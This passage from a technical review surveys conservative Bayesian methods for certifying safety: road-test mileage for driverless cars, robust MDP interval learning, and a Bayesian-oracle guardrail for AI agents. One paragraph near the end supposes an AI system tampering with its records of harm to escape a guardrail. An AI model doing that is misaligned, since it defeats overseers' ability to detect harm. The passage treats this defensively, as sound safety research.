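Most of the recent work concerns driverless cars. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, introduced a variant of the method for road tests, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended it. They compare their results with a widely cited RAND Corporation study, which used frequentist bounds to calculate how far driverless cars must be driven to demonstrate their safety.

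American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a company aims to make its cars a hundred times safer than that, and ask how many miles the cars must drive without a death to give 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

| Method | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| RAND's frequentist bound | 275 million |
| Conservative, 90% prior confidence in the target | 69 million |
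| Conservative, 10% prior confidence in the target | 476 million |

The saving in the second row is large, but it requires 90% confidence before any road test that the death rate is about one per 9 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from safety subsystems that don't rely on machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They acknowledge that more research is needed on how to support such strong priors.

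When deaths occur, the comparison reverses, and the conservative method requires more miles than a uniform prior. Supporting a somewhat stricter limit after one death takes 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior and 3.88 billion with the conservative method. After 43 deaths, supporting a limit 20% better than the human rate takes 6.4 billion and 78.9 billion miles, respectively. The gap depends heavily on the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10^−15 deaths per mile. With a floor of 10^−12, the conservative method's requirement after one death would fall from 3.88 billion to 2.2 billion miles. A company and a regulator could easily disagree about the floor, and a record with no deaths would not help settle the disagreement.

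The method also can't support any limit below ε. All of φ might lie exactly at ε, so the worst-case confidence in a lower limit would be zero even after a trillion clean miles.

Zhao and colleagues also consider what happens when a car moves to a new city or receives new software. The assessor must then also give a probability that the new conditions or version are no less safe than the old. Suppose the car has driven the 69 million clean miles that the first city required. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing there. With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million clean miles there, and with 80% confidence, about 170 million. The second city can require more miles than the first because the 90% claim about the target applied only to the first.

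More success in the old setting can even reduce confidence in the new one. Suppose the robot's owner is 99% sure that an updated policy is no less safe than the old one, but hasn't tested the update. If the old policy has completed 5,000 trials without failure, the worst-case confidence that the update's failure rate is at most 0.1% is 98%. After 30,000 such trials, it is only 82%. A record that long is unlikely if the old policy fails 0.01% of the time, but certain if it never fails. The worst-case prior places the owner's 1% doubt on the possibility that the old policy never fails and the update is less safe, so the longer record makes that possibility more likely. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) develops this approach for cars that move between seasons, using weather records and traffic measurements as evidence of how the conditions differ.

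### When conservative inference is too optimistic

The worst case covers every prior that fits the claim, but it uses only one model of the data. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) objects to the model's single accident rate for all miles. Under that model, a mile on a quiet motorway in good weather counts as much as a mile through city traffic in the rain. Popov gives each operating condition its own accident rate and treats the mix of conditions as uncertain too. In constructed examples, the single-rate predictions, including the conservative ones, could be more optimistic than those of the detailed model. Accident-free driving could even make the detailed model more pessimistic than it was at the start, for example if dangerous conditions turned out to be more common in the log than the assessor had assumed. Popov also argues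 for separate rates in a companion paper, *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (2025).

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, reply that the guarantee was only relative to the evidence and data model the assessor put in. Had the conservative calculation included the operating conditions, it would have been at least as cautious as Popov's. That is correct, but it concedes the practical point that an assessor who leaves out a relevant detail gets no warning that the "conservative" answer has stopped being conservative.

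Their own example is a monitor that checks a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records that one failure occurred but not which type, the assessor's confidence falls, and further clean operation restores it. But suppose the failure is logged as a missed danger, and the assessor has set a floor on the total failure rate but not on the rate of each type. Among monitors that meet the target, the worst prior can then give probability only to those whose failures are all needless interventions. A missed danger rules out all of these monitors, so the confidence drops to zero permanently.

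With a separate floor for each type, confidence can recover, but slowly. After about 900 billion clean decisions and one failure of known type, the assessor needs about 10 trillion more clean decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as when the type is unknown. A less detailed log can therefore lead to a more favourable result for the same monitor. When a log is incomplete, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and reporting the lowest.

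Doubt about independence has a similar effect to doubt about the updated policy. Salako and Muhammad use a model in which each result can depend on the last, and let the assessor be unsure whether the results are independent. Clean results at first raise the worst-case confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the run continues long enough, that confidence falls and eventually approaches zero, however small the initial doubt, because a very long clean run becomes better evidence of persistently easy conditions than of a good monitor.

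The most conservative prior also depends on the question being asked. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst-case probability that a system will complete its next m uses without failure. For the robot, with the same 90% claim and thousand clean trials, the probability that the next thousand trials are also clean is at least 88.1%. The prior that produces this figure puts the remaining 10% at a violation rate of 0.082%. Higher rates would make future violations more likely, but the clean record makes those rates less plausible. If the same prior were used to check the 0.1% limit, it would give 100% confidence, because it puts no weight above 0.1%.

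The prediction is more reassuring over shorter periods, with a probability of at least 98.6% that the next hundred trials will all be clean. Bishop and colleagues proposed releasing cars in stages on this basis, with each stage's clean record justifying a larger stage, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe.

### Intervals that react to conflicting data

The same idea applies to the transition probabilities of an MDP. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, give each transition a prior interval from L to U instead of a single prior. They also give it a range of strengths, which are numbers of imagined observations. After N real observations, k of which led to the next state in question, the upper end becomes

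U′ = (sU + k) / (s + N),

where s is a strength. If every next state's observed frequency is at or below its upper limit, s is the highest strength in the range. If any frequency exceeds its upper limit, the data conflict with the prior, and s switches to the lowest strength so that the data count for more. The lower end follows the same rule with the lower limits.

Suppose the prior interval is 0.001% to 0.05% for a violation and 99% to 100% for a clean trial, with prior strengths from 1,000 to 10,000. A thousand clean trials reduce the upper end for a violation to 0.045%. Four violations in a thousand trials conflict with the prior, and the interval becomes 0.037% to 0.225%, nearly four times as wide as the prior interval. Without the switch in prior strength, the upper end would have been only 0.082%, which would have obscured the conflict.

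Even the wider interval lies entirely below the observed frequency of 0.4%, while the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.91%. The formula gives the posterior mean for a prior with mean U and strength s, so the interval shows how much the posterior mean depends on the prior. The interval doesn't account for chance in the data, so it has no error level.

Suilen and colleagues compared these intervals with ones based on Hoeffding's inequality, which contain the true MDP with probability at least 99%. On each of six test problems, including a slippery grid and a simplified aircraft collision problem, the updating intervals led to an optimal policy first, though the Hoeffding intervals did about as well on some. The updating intervals also predicted the policy's performance more closely, and their predictions were usually conservative.

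The updating intervals give up the 99% guarantee in return. Their only comparable assurance is that they converge to the true probabilities in the long run if the system doesn't change. With the settings in the experiments, an interval is only about one percentage point wide after 1,000 observations, although an observed frequency near 50% typically misses the true probability by 1.6 points. If the true probability is 50%, the interval contains it only 22% of the time. The predictions probably stayed cautious because the calculation used the worst value for every transition at once.

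The updating intervals have a clear advantage when the system changes. Suilen and colleagues capped the strength so that old data can't outweigh new data indefinitely, then swapped the transition probabilities partway through learning. Only the updating intervals led to optimal policies both before and after the swap. They left the Hoeffding intervals out of this test because the Hoeffding guarantee assumes a fixed system.

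### Keeping every plausible hypothesis

An engineer can also take the worst case over hypotheses, using the posterior to decide which ones to include. Suppose one hypothesis has 99% of the posterior weight and implies that an action is harmless, while another has 1% and implies that the action will certainly cause harm. The average probability of harm is then 1%, but it is 100% if the second hypothesis is true.

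Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail for AI systems that would block this action. Before each action, it does the following:

1. Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight.
2. Keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
3. Calculate the probability of harm under every hypothesis kept, and take the highest.
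4. Block the action if this exceeds a threshold C.

If the true hypothesis is among those kept, the highest harm probability can't be below the real one. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the truth stays in the set at every step, provided that

α < δ · P(truth),

where P(truth) is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. By Ville's inequality, which the ratio bound also uses, the probability that the truth's posterior weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. The data don't have to be independent, and the system may choose its actions based on earlier results.

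With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and δ = 5%, α must be below 0.000049, so a hypothesis with a posterior weight of one in 20,000 can still block an action. Suppose only two hypotheses remain, one in which the robot never breaks the constraint and one in which it does so in 0.1% of trials. Removing the second takes over 9,900 clean trials, more than three times as many as a Clopper–Pearson certificate requires. The extra trials are needed because each hypothesis has a low prior weight. The ratio bound is similarly more conservative when the prior predicted the data poorly.

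Another problem with the condition is that P(truth) is unknown unless all the hypotheses start with equal weight. The prior-posterior ratio from the previous section avoids this problem by comparing each hypothesis's posterior weight with its own prior weight. But it may keep infinitely many hypotheses from an infinite list, while the rule based on α always keeps a finite number.

Bengio and colleagues give a simpler bound for independent data, based on the single hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. With enough data, the harm probability under this hypothesis is at least as high as the true one. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so an engineer can't tell when the bound starts to hold.

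### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Each action has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features earn a reward. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible lists, all equally likely at the start. Rewards vary randomly, and if one exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game. The agent prefers high rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety. A game lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail blocks every action.

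Over 10,000 games at each setting, the results depended mostly on α. With α close to 0, where the guarantee holds, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and both explosions and rewards were rare. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the device often exploded. With intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average harm probability, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The simpler bound for independent data was about as restrictive as a small α, although the data in this game weren't independent.

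The guarantee therefore did not help much in this game. For any α above 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees no positive probability that the truth stays in the set. Bengio and colleagues found that the harm estimates were too low less often than the theory allows. But at large values of α, this was mainly because the estimates were high enough for the safer actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, they were usually too low. A guardrail can thus do well on average and still fail on the actions it is meant to stop, as the single multiplier did on slippery ground.

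A guardrail given the true hypothesis also had many explosions when C was 10%. Twenty-five actions that each carry a 10% risk cause at least one explosion 93% of the time, so even an exact limit on each action's risk can allow a high risk over a whole game.

The cautious rule has an advantage over an average if an AI system learns to interfere with the records of harm instead of avoiding harm. The hypotheses "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" make the same predictions until the first interference, so no earlier data can separate them. With a small enough α, the set is likely to keep both. If the "harm occurred" hypothesis counts interference as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. The open problems that Bengio and colleagues list include excessive caution, the computation needed to find the most pessimistic hypothesis, and the errors of a neural network that approximates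 the posterior.

### When the truth has no weight

The cautious-hypothesis bound fails if the true hypothesis isn't among those considered. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, harm occurs in 50% of cases, but the engineer considers only two hypotheses, 40% and 60%, with equal weight. Neither fits better in the long run, so the posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other. Whenever it favours 40% strongly enough, the guardrail drops the 60% hypothesis and reports a highest harm probability of 40%, which is too low. This happens repeatedly for any fixed α above zero.

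The updating intervals have the same weakness in their set of possible transitions. Suilen and colleagues assume that engineers know which transitions are possible, and any transition the engineers rule out keeps a probability of zero in every later model. If the engineers forget that the arm can reach the marked zone from some position, the worst case over all the other transitions still leaves that one out.

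Conservative Bayesian inference is less exposed, because its set of priors allows any violation rate above the floor. The engineers can still be wrong about φ, the floor, or the assumption that every trial has the same violation rate.
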